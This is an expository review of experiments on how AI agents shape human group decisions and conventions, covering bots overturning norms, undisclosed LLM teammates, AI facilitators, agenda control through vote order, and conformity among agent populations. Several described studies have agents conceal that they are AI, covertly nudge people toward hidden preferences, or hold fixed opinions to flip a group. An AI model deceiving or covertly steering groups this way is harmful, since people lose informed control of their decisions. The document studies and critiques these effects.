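One agent on a panel with three people already makes up a quarter of the group. But Centola's players met anonymously, so they couldn't tell whether they had met six holdouts or the same one six times. The people on the panel would know that the agent was the only holdout.

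### Programs as the committed minority

Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, used simple computer programs, or bots, to overturn a group's choice. Each of the 20 groups had 12 members, two to four of them bots. The researchers told the human members that they sat on a company board choosing between two products to invest in, Eta and Tao. After each round, members saw what share of the others had chosen each product, but not who had chosen what. At first, most of the bots followed the majority to help the group settle on one product. Once all the people had chosen that product in the same round, every bot switched to the other one and stayed there.

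The bots' alternative spread through 16 of the 20 groups, usually very quickly once it had taken off. Some people tried it while it was still unpopular, and others joined once it was clearly winning. People were also more likely to choose a product that had just gained support, even after accounting for how many members already backed it. The researchers had warned participants that the study involved some deception, but hadn't mentioned bots.

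This nearly demonstrates that programs can overturn a human norm, but the norm was weak. In 18 of the groups, people had settled on the first product in only one to three rounds, with the bots' help. The payment rules also favoured the bots. Members earned a bonus only if all 12 players, bots included, chose the same product, and the bonus shrank with every round. Because the bots never compromised, people could earn it only by adopting the bots' choice, whereas a real panel can usually outvote an agent or switch it off.

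Ye and Zino describe Centola's confederates as computer bots too, although Centola and colleagues call them only confederates. If they were bots, that experiment is the stronger example, because its groups had clearly established their names and its players didn't need unanimity to get paid. In both experiments, however, the minority followed a fixed script. Nobody appears to have published an equivalent test in which agents built on language models join a group of people and overturn its existing norm. A full test would also remove the agents afterwards to see whether people kept the new norm.

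People can also adapt to a predictable group member by doing the opposite of what it does. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had people and AI agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads that became slower as more players used them. In 24 mixed groups of 20, the agents tended to crowd onto one road, and people increasingly took the other, which benefited them. In groups of 15 agents and five people, people's journeys averaged 44 minutes and agents' averaged 80.

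### Language-model agents in a new group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how language-model agents affect a convention while it is forming. Groups of 24 played a description game, with AI agents filling from none to three quarters of the places. In each of 40 rounds, members were randomly paired, and both partners saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each wrote one English sentence describing it, then saw the other's sentence and a computer's score for how similar the two were in meaning. Each person earned more when the sentences were more similar. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not whether their group contained any agents or how many.

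The researchers measured agreement as the average similarity between all the members' final sentences. The last column of the table shows the share of all possible pairs that consist of one person and one agent, calculated from the group sizes.

| AI share | People and agents | Final agreement | Change from the all-human group | Person–agent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 and 0 | 0.70 | – | 0% |
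| 12.5% | 21 and 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% | 23% |
| 33.3% | 16 and 8 | 0.53 | −23.1% | 46% |
| 50% | 12 and 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% | 52% |
| 75% | 6 and 18 | 0.73 | +4% | 39% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents adapt to people and help them agree, that neither side fully gives way when agents make up a middle share of the group, and that people adopt the agents' way of speaking when agents make up 75 per cent. To support this, they measured how far each side moved towards the other's starting point. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further than the people, though with so few agents the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the other three mixed groups, people moved significantly further than the agents.

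The drop in agreement at middle shares may partly reflect the mix of pairs being averaged. Suppose that people agree fairly well with other people, and agents with other agents, but neither group influences the other. Average agreement would still be low at middle shares, where about half of all pairs consist of a person and an agent. It would recover at 75 per cent, where 55 per cent of pairs consist of two agents. This can't explain the rise at 12.5 per cent, but the drop alone doesn't show that agents stopped people from agreeing with one another.

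The content of the sentences is better evidence that people changed. Members of the 12.5 per cent group typically compared the figure to something real, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while members of the 75 per cent group listed shapes, using words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". Each sentence was scored from 0 to 1 for how far it compared the figure to something real, and the average was 0.80 in the first group and 0.05 in the second. People wrote a quarter of the sentences in the second group. If theirs had still scored around 0.80, the average would have been at least 0.20, so they must have largely given up such comparisons.

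The group with the most agents therefore agreed about as well as the all-human group, but on a different kind of description, a difference that measuring agreement alone would not have shown. Chen and colleagues argue that this kind was worse because earlier research found that people communicate more efficiently with a short comparison than with a list of parts. Newcomers might also find the lists harder to learn.

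It took fewer agents to influence the group's wording than its ideas. The researchers traced each word that lasted to the end back to whoever used it most when it first appeared, adjusting for the numbers of people and agents. A score of 50 per cent means that agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. Eight agents scored 60.7 per cent for wording but much lower for ideas. When agents made up half the group, their score for ideas overtook their score for wording, and when they made up three-quarters, all the lasting ideas were traceable to them.

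### Why the agents had so much influence

Chen and colleagues give two causes. First, the agents all ran on the same model, so they described the figure in similar ways before they had met anyone. Someone who met three agents in a row would read nearly the same sentence three times, whereas three people might describe a rabbit, a dancer and a boat. Second, the agents changed their sentences less from round to round than people did. People borrowed more from their partners in the first 20 rounds, and by the time their wording settled, many of the phrases in circulation came from agents.

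The researchers tested the second cause with three more groups, each with eight agents and 16 people. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners and those in another to keep their own wording. In the third, they used a smaller version of the model, which was less consistent between rounds. The last column of the next table shows the agents' contribution to ideas divided by their contribution to wording.

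| Agents (a third of the group) | Final agreement | Ideas relative to wording |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate partners | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents influenced the group's ideas more, but the group agreed less. They made up a larger share of the group than the confederates who succeeded in Centola's experiment, yet they didn't bring the group together around their own descriptions. One likely reason is that Centola's players had to match a name exactly, while players in this game could earn something for a partly similar sentence. Agents that imitated their partners influenced ideas less and did no detectable harm to agreement, so an operator who wants people to keep control of a group's norms could start by making its agents more adaptable.

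These results need repeating, because the numbers of participants imply that Chen and colleagues ran only one group per condition. Members of a group copy one another, so a phrase that catches on early by luck can affect all 24 of them. The significance tests compare individuals or pairs, so they can't show how much a second group under the same conditions would have differed. All the groups also described the same figure, and all the agents came from one model family, Qwen2.5. The participants were recruited from Chinese universities and wrote in English, and they may have copied the agents' phrasing partly because it seemed more fluent. The shares at which the pattern changed shouldn't be used as safe limits for other groups.

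### Resistance to partners who seem to be AI

After the game, Chen and colleagues showed each person nine of the rounds that person had played. For each round, they asked whether the person thought the partner was a human or an AI, and how willing they were to adopt the partner's sentence. Willingness was 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when people thought the partner was an AI, after adjusting for how similar the sentence was to their own and to the group's average.

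People were also more willing to adopt sentences close to the group's average. Chen and colleagues interpret this as conformity pressure, but the game paid people for similarity, so adopting a typical sentence also helped them earn money. As agents became more numerous, their phrases made up more of that average, so both conformity and payment would have pushed people toward the agents' phrases.

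The resistance disappeared in the 75 per cent group, where people were 0.88 points more willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it. But they agreed less with their group's final description than people in the groups with fewer agents did, which looks more like going along with the group than being persuaded. Only six people were in the 75 per cent group, so both findings are tentative.

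The questionnaire can't show that suspecting an AI makes people resist its wording, because they may have disliked a sentence first and so guessed that an AI wrote it. To find out, researchers would have to label the same sentences at random as human or AI. Chen and colleagues still argue that hiding an agent's identity removes a protection, because people can't resist an AI's influence if they don't know it is there. This is plausible, but the experiment had no group in which people knew which members were agents. The protection would also help little in undisclosed groups unless people could identify the agents themselves.

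### Can people tell?

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 905 people in 572 groups of three. Some groups were all human, and others included one or two AI agents. The groups chatted for ten minutes about how to survive a plane crash in freezing conditions, what a self-driving car should do in a fatal dilemma, or the plot of a film. Everyone appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob. The agents wrote casually, made occasional mistakes and were told never to reveal that they were AI. The researchers didn't mention AI until the end, when they asked people whether each teammate had been human or AI.

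People correctly identified 30.8 per cent of the agents but also mistook 27.6 per cent of the humans for AI. Their accuracy did not differ between tasks.

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,572 such judgements by 786 people and found that people were no better than chance at telling agents from humans. Of the 462 times that someone judged a teammate to be an AI, 245 were wrong, so if people had resisted every teammate they thought was an AI, they would have resisted more humans than agents. This paper shares its lead author, tasks and group design with the earlier one, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

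A computer could identify the agents very accurately from features of the chats, but people relied on the wrong signs. They suspected teammates who replied quickly, wrote fluently or seemed to follow a script, though these signs had little to do with who was an AI. People who knew more about AI were no better at spotting the agents. On average, people rated agents as slightly less human than real people (5.1 compared with 5.4 out of 7), but this didn't help them tell whether a particular teammate was an AI.

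These results apply most directly to short text chats with strangers. Agents may be easier to spot when they stay in a group for months, or when they have a distinctive style, as the shape-listing agents in the tangram game did. People told to look out for AI might also be better at spotting them.

### What undisclosed teammates did to the discussion

In the experiment with 905 people, Yan and colleagues gave each agent one of two styles. Supportive agents encouraged others and looked for agreement, while contrarian agents questioned assumptions and raised objections. Afterwards, people rated their group's psychological safety, meaning how safe they felt taking risks, admitting mistakes and raising problems. Two raters who didn't know which groups contained agents scored the quality of each discussion.

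One contrarian agent in a group with two people lowered psychological safety by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups, and two such agents with one person lowered it by 0.88. A single contrarian agent also lowered discussion quality by 0.86, while a single supportive agent raised it by 0.59 without significantly changing psychological safety. These figures may describe only one of the three tasks, because the statistical model let the effects differ between tasks. The main results didn't change after accounting for how well people had detected the agents.

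How safe people feel in a group affects what they are willing to say. In the hidden profile, for example, the team leader may not mention a6 if a teammate called Stuart has attacked every suggestion so far. But Yan and colleagues measured how people felt after ten minutes with strangers. A norm against speaking up would have to last beyond the meeting, which the experiment didn't test.

The contrarian agents also improved people's performance on the survival task. Each person ranked the items alone before and after the discussion, and the researchers compared both rankings with an expert's. People in groups with one contrarian agent improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, and those in groups with two supportive agents improved by 0.62 more. Since agents with opposite styles both helped, some of the gain may have come from the agents' knowledge of survival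 rather than their behavior. The agents did not reliably change people's performance on the other two tasks.

The experiment had no human actor playing the contrarian, so it can't show whether people react differently to an AI contrarian than to a human one. The researchers also didn't tell any of the groups about the AI agents. People might take objections less personally if they knew that a program had been told to raise them, which would protect their sense of safety. They might also find the objections easier to ignore, and lose the benefit on the survival task.

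## How an AI steers what a group discusses and chooses

The agents in Yan and colleagues' groups took part as ordinary members, but an AI facilitator can also affect the outcome, even if it never states a preference. On the hiring panel, it might choose the first topic, decide what to call the eight-month gap in A's work history, choose whom to ask for an opinion, write the summary and propose which applicants to compare first. Human chairs have always had these powers, but one model can use them in the same way in thousands of meetings.

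### Which topics come up

A group can only consider what someone mentions. In *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams*, Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl (2024) measured how much an AI assistant's remarks change what a team talks about. Twenty teams of three or four people, 69 people in total, had 40 minutes on a video call to solve a puzzle about treasure chests. The chests held gems and could carry curses, and each team had to work out the rules behind five curses. The octopus curse, for example, applied when none of the gems touched.

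An "AI Puzzle Master" joined each call as a black screen with a voice. It played recorded clues at fixed times and couldn't answer questions. Half the teams heard helpful clues, for example that the octopus rule was about how far apart the gems were, while the other half heard misleading ones, for example that it was about their sizes. The researchers also varied the voice, using an actor's for half the teams and an obviously synthetic one for the rest.

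Teams were 1.5 times as likely to discuss a curse just after the assistant mentioned it as at other times. The effect didn't differ significantly between helpful and misleading clues or between the two voices.

This effect is unsurprising, since a stuck team has every reason to discuss a hint. It is more troubling that false clues also had this effect, because a team needs time to find out that a clue is wrong, and on a 40-minute task that leaves less time for everything else. No team had a human Puzzle Master, so the experiment didn't test whether people would have followed a person's hints any less.

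An agent that takes part in live conversation can change the subject less obviously. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 pairs of people who already knew each other to advise a fictional school with the help of Lisa, a voice agent built on GPT-4o. The researchers gave Lisa a hidden preference on each question and told it to nudge people towards that preference. In one of three arrangements, each person consulted Lisa privately in a side room. When one participant asked about cooking as a way for students to bond, Lisa praised the idea and then suggested that students trace a spice's journey across the world to their plates. This suited its hidden preference for teaching students to see humanity as one interconnected system.

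Another pair had agreed to focus on cultural experiences before they went to their side rooms, but they came back talking about trade, which shaped the rest of their discussion. Johnson and colleagues report that people in the side rooms rarely noticed Lisa's influence, because it praised their ideas when making its suggestions. The study had no version of Lisa without a preference, so some of these conversations might have turned to trade anyway.

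The side rooms also let each person control what the other heard. People often repeated only the points that supported their own position, and they sometimes said Lisa agreed with them when it may not have. An agent's influence on a group can therefore depend on which member passes on its points.

### What things are called

One of Zvelebilova's teams, which heard misleading clues in the actor's voice, called the gems "diamonds" seven times in the first 15 minutes and never "gems". The assistant's first clue then used the word "gems", and the team said "gem" all eight times they mentioned them before the second clue. The first clue had only confused the team, and one member later suggested that the clues were meant to mislead them.

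To see whether this was typical, Zvelebilova and colleagues tracked how often each team used the assistant's own word for each curse. They compared the change after a clue with the change for curses that the clue hadn't mentioned. Adding up the coefficients of their statistical model gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Voice | Helpful clues | Misleading clues |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | +15 | +11 |
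| Synthetic | +6 | −1 |

When the AI spoke in an actor's voice, misleading clues changed people's vocabulary almost as much as helpful ones did. Teams that heard misleading clues in a synthetic voice kept their own words. Each condition had only five teams, so the exact figures are uncertain, but whether the voice sounded human seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the clues were helpful.

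The researchers put more emphasis on another result. Teams with misleading clues adopted the assistant's words for minor items even though they resisted its words for the curses. They suggest that people were too busy checking the clue to notice the rest of the assistant's wording. But the only minor items were the gems and the symbols on the chests, and the assistant never mentioned the symbols, so the finding depends on the single word "gem".

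Distrusting the assistant did not reliably protect people from its influence. People rated the misleading assistant as less trustworthy and less intelligent than the helpful one, and 77 per cent of all participants disagreed that the assistant was part of their team, but its words still entered their conversations.

These effects can also last after the AI is gone. In an experiment in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), 97 people answered five customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to be either warm or formal. Each person then spoke face to face with a researcher for about five minutes about how a service team should handle complaints. The researcher didn't know which version the person had used.

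An average remark in these interviews contained 3.00 words that the person's own ChatGPT had used, compared with 2.79 that ChatGPT had used with someone in the other condition. The second figure shows how much overlap the task alone would produce. The difference is statistically significant but amounts to only about one extra word in every five remarks. Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably have a similar effect, but argue that a sheet differs because an organisation can read and edit it before handing it out.

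Neither experiment tested whether a word changed a decision, and calling a diamond a gem makes no difference to the puzzle. A name could matter more when it carries a judgement. Suppose the agent listed the gap in A's work history as an "unexplained absence" and the panel members then used this phrase with one another. They would be discussing the gap as a problem, perhaps without knowing anything more about it.

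### Who is asked to speak

In the hiring panel's hidden profile, suppose the agent asks only the director for a full account, and the other two simply agree. The panel hears three facts for A and four for B, so it chooses B. If the agent also asks the finance officer, the panel hears five facts for A, which puts A ahead. A single invitation to speak can therefore reverse the decision, and nobody is likely to object to it.

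An agent can steer a group fairly by asking every member to contribute. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 281 groups of five, who had ten minutes in a text chat to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. The full set of 30 facts clearly favoured Eldoron, but each member's own information sheet favoured Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a written reminder to share what they knew, some had a sixth person as facilitator, and the rest had GPT-4o as facilitator, which sent a message every 90 seconds. The human and AI facilitators had the same instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep track of pros and cons. Neither had seen any of the facts.

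| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts shared favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator shared about three more facts than groups with no help, without sending more messages. One likely reason is that the AI addressed a member by name in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for human facilitators. Yet these groups did not make better decisions. The differences in the last row are not statistically significant, so they don't show that the AI made decisions worse either.

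The middle row helps explain why by showing how often Eldoron would have won if groups had simply counted the good and bad points raised in their discussion. Even without help, most groups had heard enough to get the right answer, but only about half as many chose it. Facts about Myloria, everyone's initial favourite, were almost twice as strongly associated with a group's choice as facts about Eldoron. An agent that draws out facts can't do much to improve the choice when members give those facts too little weight.

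A public request also puts social pressure on the person named, because everyone can see whether they reply. Some participants welcomed the prompts, while one said, "it made me feel a bit pressured". People rated the AI as more distracting than the human facilitators. The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the facilitators' messages, so it also took up far more of the screen.

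Agents also need turns to speak, and Johnson and colleagues found that people gave them turns out of politeness. In another arrangement, Lisa sat at the same virtual table as the pair and could raise a hand. People felt free to make Lisa wait, but they rarely ignored it completely. They invited it to speak during lulls and asked it to check conclusions they had already agreed on. Each invitation gave Lisa another chance to argue for its hidden preference.

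Several participants said they were more patient with Lisa than they would have been alone, because their partner was watching. "You're afraid of the judgment of other humans," one explained. They didn't want to look rude in front of a friend, though they weren't worried about offending Lisa. This resembles the "indirect" normative influence that Deutsch and Gerard thought a machine could have.

### What a summary keeps

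A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose everyone on the panel reads out all their notes, and the agent reasonably shortens the discussion by keeping only the points that at least two people made. The panel has heard seven facts for A, but the summary includes only one of them (a1), alongside four facts for B (b1, b2, b3 and b4). The summary brings back the shared information bias that reading out the notes had overcome.

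Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested whether LLM facilitators steer group decisions about real money. In two experiments, 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. They completed three rounds, each with a different set of three charities. In every round, members divided a budget individually, discussed it in a text chat for five minutes and then divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over the real donations.

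The first experiment compared three AI models as facilitators. The second used only Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 675 people in 225 groups. It is more useful here because each group also had a round with no facilitator. In one of the other two rounds, the AI mainly summarised the discussion. In the other, it followed a list of common problems in group discussion, such as agreeing too early, and stepped in when it detected one.

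Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room for improvement because a typical group already scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first discussion. The Global Fund for Women's share of the money, however, was 5.5 percentage points lower with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. With three charities, the average share is 33 per cent, so the larger drop is about a sixth of an average share.

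Parisi and colleagues had planned to test agreement and describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and about one would probably have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. These two results passed a much stricter threshold (p < 0.001), which makes chance a less likely explanation, provided the test accounted for group members influencing one another. The evidence would still be far more convincing if researchers predicted the shift in advance and then found it in a new experiment.

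The cause is also unclear. Based on the chats, the researchers suggest that facilitators repeated unusual proposals, which made the numbers in them more prominent and perhaps more respectable. This would explain why the AI changed allocations, but not why it lowered this charity's share, since unusual proposals can be high or low. If repetition were the main cause, the summarising facilitator should have had the larger effect, but it had the smaller one.

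The facilitators had plenty of opportunity to influence the discussion. In rounds with the summarising AI, the AI wrote 186 words on average and the three people together wrote 128, so the AI produced about 59 per cent of the text that members had in front of them when they made their final decision.

Most people preferred having a facilitator, and many said this was because it had made the discussion more inclusive (90 of those who preferred the summarising AI and 106 of those who preferred the problem-spotting AI). Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion" because participation was no more equal. They measured inequality by the variance in how many messages each member sent, which was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summarising AI and 2.14 with the problem-spotting AI. People also sent slightly fewer messages when an AI was present.

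"Illusion" may be too strong, because someone who sends two messages and sees both in the summary has some reason to feel more included than someone whose two messages go unanswered. Message counts don't measure this difference. People cited feeling more included as a reason for their preference, but their ratings of how far they had felt heard, given right after each round, were no higher with a facilitator. The average was 4.5 out of 5 without one and 4.4 with either AI. Whether or not people had good reason to feel more included, a group's approval of its facilitator is poor evidence that the facilitator has not influenced the decision.

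### The order of the votes

An agent can also change a decision after the discussion has ended. Suppose there is a third applicant, C, and the panel members rank the three as follows.

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director | A | B | C |
| Finance officer | B | C | A |
| Team leader | C | A | B |

An AI agent proposes that a group choosing among three applicants hold a majority vote between two of them, then another between the winner and the third. This sounds like a sensible way to simplify the choice.

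In a vote between A and B, A wins two to one, with the votes of the director and the team leader. B beats C with the votes of the director and the finance officer, and C beats A with the votes of the finance officer and the team leader. This circle of majority preferences is called a Condorcet cycle. Each applicant would lose to one of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

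| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Panel's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The applicant held back until the second vote gets the job. An agent can therefore make A win just by suggesting that the group vote on B and C first, without saying anything about the applicants or changing any of the three members' rankings. Political scientists call this power "agenda control." An agent can also decide the outcome unintentionally. If it always takes options in alphabetical order, the group votes on A and B first, and C gets the job.

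The trick works fully only if there is a cycle. If the team leader ranked the applicants C, B, A instead, B would beat both of the others and win in any order. Cycles are fairly rare in small groups. Three people can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, which is about 6 per cent if every ranking is equally likely. Colleagues often share some views, which usually makes cycles less common, but having more options makes them more common.

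Members can also resist by not voting for their favourite. If the panel starts with A and B, the director can foresee that A will win and then lose to C, the director's last choice. The director can vote for B in the first round instead, and B will then win both votes. But this requires knowing how the others rank the applicants. An agent that has talked to each member before the meeting may be the only participant with that knowledge, and it would need the same knowledge to choose a favourable order. A panel could avoid the problem by holding a vote on each of the three pairs, which would reveal the cycle and show that the majority has no clear favourite.

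This example illustrates a property of voting rules. It shows what an agent could do if it controlled the agenda, but it is not evidence that agents do this.

### When a shift is an improvement

Parisi and colleagues treat the shift in donations as a risk because a facilitator that people took to be neutral changed where real money went. But the division a group reaches without help isn't necessarily the right one. Three strangers with five minutes to talk may accept the first proposal because it is easy. The problem-spotting facilitator stepped in most often when people gave no reasons or agreed too soon. If its questions made them think harder and they then gave less to one charity, the new division may have matched their values better.

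The shift is harder to defend if the AI caused it by repeating a stray number, because few members would accept that as a reason to take money from a charity. The average allocations don't show which of these two explanations is right. Researchers could learn more by showing members both allocations afterwards and asking which they endorsed, or by having the AI repeat randomly chosen proposals and measuring how far each one moves the result.

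A small shift can matter when many groups use the same model. Human chairs have different habits, so some of their effects cancel out across committees. If one model reduced the same charity's share by 5.5 percentage points in every group, a million-dollar fund would give that charity $55,000 less, and no single group would notice anything unusual. Parisi and colleagues didn't test human facilitators, so it is unknown whether people would have moved the money less.

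A shift is easier to judge when the decision has a right answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile much like the hiring panel's. Each group chose among three candidates for a university post. The right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member could see only six of the ten ratings for each candidate, four that all members saw and two that no other member saw.

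The facilitator was GPT-5, which had no access to the ratings. Whenever someone sent a message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how much they would help. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member or argue against an early consensus. It sent the highest-scoring response only if the score was above 70. In some groups everyone saw its messages, while in others it wrote to each member privately.

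| | No facilitator | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all three chose the right candidate | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| Private facts shared about the right candidate (out of 6) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |

Both kinds of facilitation significantly increased correct decisions. The AI didn't know which candidate was right, so it couldn't have pushed groups towards that person on purpose. It improved their decisions by changing how they discussed the choice.

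It is less clear how the AI improved the groups' choices. Groups shared significantly more private facts only when the AI wrote to everyone, yet their choices improved just as much when it messaged members privately. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as successful only if all three members chose the right candidate. Facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, and their members sent about 60 per cent more messages expressing agreement. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from persuading the last member of a group that was already leaning the right way. This is useful on a panel that must agree, but the same push towards unanimity would do harm in a group that was leaning the wrong way.

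That difference might also explain why Alsobay's facilitator didn't improve decisions. Alsobay's participants all started with information favouring the same wrong city, so agreeing was easy and usually led to a mistake. In the newer experiment, members' information pointed to different candidates. No wrong candidate began with a majority, and members had an obvious reason to share what they knew. They also had a clear rule for choosing, whereas Alsobay's groups had to judge how much a humid climate should count against a city. The newer facilitator used a more recent model and spoke when it judged that a message would help, instead of every 90 seconds. Because all of these things changed at once, we can't tell from the two experiments which difference mattered. A real panel whose members all start out favouring B is closer to Alsobay's groups, and probably shouldn't expect the larger benefit.

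Political questions often have no right answer, and a group may want a position that all its members can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for finding such positions, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write down their opinions on an issue, and the AI drafts a statement that they might all endorse. They criticise the draft, and the AI revises it. The researchers trained the system to maximise the group's approval of its statements.

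In experiments with 5,734 people, participants rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that they preferred the AI's statement in 56 per cent of cases, a modest advantage, and that groups became less divided after AI mediation but not after discussion without a mediator. This suggests that the drafting and revising helped reduce division, beyond any effect of hearing other people's opinions.

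Whoever writes the statement that everyone else reacts to has a lot of power, though. A draft can win broad approval and still leave someone out. Suppose four of a group's five members rate one draft at 7 out of 7 and the fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate a blander draft at 5. The first draft wins on average (5.8 against 5) and would win a vote by four to one, even though the fifth member can't accept it. In the experiments, the AI's statements presented the majority's position better than the human mediators' did, and did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's. This is some evidence that the AI didn't win approval by leaving out dissenters.

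Later commentary has mostly accepted the results but questioned how much to conclude from them. *Computation and Deliberation: The Ghost in the Habermas Machine*, a reply in Communications of the ACM, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that there has been much speculation about such tools but relatively little testing. The concern about relationships applies most to groups that have to keep working together. Members who approve a well-written draft may never have had to explain themselves to one another, and may discover how differently they read it only when they try to act on it.

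## Influence inside groups made of AI agents

In the groups described so far, people took part in the discussion or at least read it. When AI agents confer among themselves, people may see only the conclusion. Suppose the hiring panel's AI agent passes the files to four other agents, the five of them confer, and the panel receives a single line: "All five reviewers recommend A." The panel can't tell whether the agents reached that view separately or whether one misread a reference and the others adopted its conclusion. Conferring can make the agents' errors more alike, which lowers the effective number of independent judgements.

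### How strongly agents follow a majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia measured how much an agent's choice depends on what the rest of its group has chosen (*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*). They gave each agent one of two opinions at random, with no reason to prefer either. They then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the others' current opinions and asked it to choose again.

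Let m be the first option's lead, meaning its supporters minus the other option's supporters, divided by the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents support the first option, m is 0.2. For almost every model, the chance that an agent chose the first option was close to

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2βm))

The number β is the "majority force". An agent with a β of 0 ignores the group and chooses at random. The table gives an agent's chance of siding with majorities of different sizes.

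| Majority force β | 60% of the group | 80% of the group | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 65% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | 77% | 88% |
| 3 | 77% | 97% | 99.8% |

When β is 1, agents join a 60 per cent majority about 60 per cent of the time, so the majority stays roughly the same size. When β is below 1, any majority tends to shrink towards an even split, and when it is above 1, a small lead that arose by chance tends to grow.

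Complete agreement requires more than this. With a β of 3, each agent in a unanimous group has a 0.25 per cent chance of dissenting at its next turn, so a group of 1,000 would usually contain two or three dissenters. The β needed for full agreement is about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew, so each had a critical size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested.

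AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these sizes with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom someone can socialise without rigid rules. The comparison is loose, because Dunbar's number concerns relationships that people have to keep up, whereas each agent only read a list of everyone's opinions. A thousand people might also converge if they could watch a running tally. The trend across models is more informative. The critical size rose steeply with a model's general ability, and since these models are all more than two years old, current ones may well agree in larger groups.

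### Agreement on a view the agents don't favour

Following the majority does no harm when the options are equally good. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the procedure with nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy against fossil fuels. Models often lean towards one side of such a pair, so the researchers added a bias, h, to the rule:

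P = 1 / (1 + e^(−2β(m + h)))

The bias works like a permanent extra lead for the option the agents prefer. If β is 2 and h is 0.1 in favour of A, an agent in an evenly split group chooses A 60 per cent of the time. But if 48 of 50 agents already support B, an agent chooses A only 4 per cent of the time, which is just enough to keep support for A at 4 per cent. The group can stay like this for a long time, although it would have moved to A from an even start. With a stronger bias, where h is 0.5, an agent facing the same majority chooses A 16 per cent of the time, so support for A grows until A wins.

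Both outcomes occurred in the simulations. Groups of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B always moved from an even split towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 45 of the 50 agents started with "biological sex classification", nearly every group stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running on the same model always returned to renewable energy. The theory predicted that groups could become trapped on more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for ChatGPT.

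A temporary intervention can also leave a group stuck in a new opinion. When the researchers added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50 and then removed them, the group kept its new view. According to the paper, "small numbers" of hostile agents can do this, but 35 newcomers would make up 41 per cent of the combined group, which an operator would probably notice. In the paper, "misalignment" means only that the group settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, which could be better or worse for people. The agents also gave no reasons, so nobody had a chance to argue the group out of its position.

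### How group size changes a bias

AI agents can reach agreement without seeing the whole group. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery and colleagues had agents play a naming game much like the one in Centola's experiment. Shared conventions emerged even though each agent interacted with only one partner at a time. The groups also favoured some words over others even when individual agents had no preference between them.

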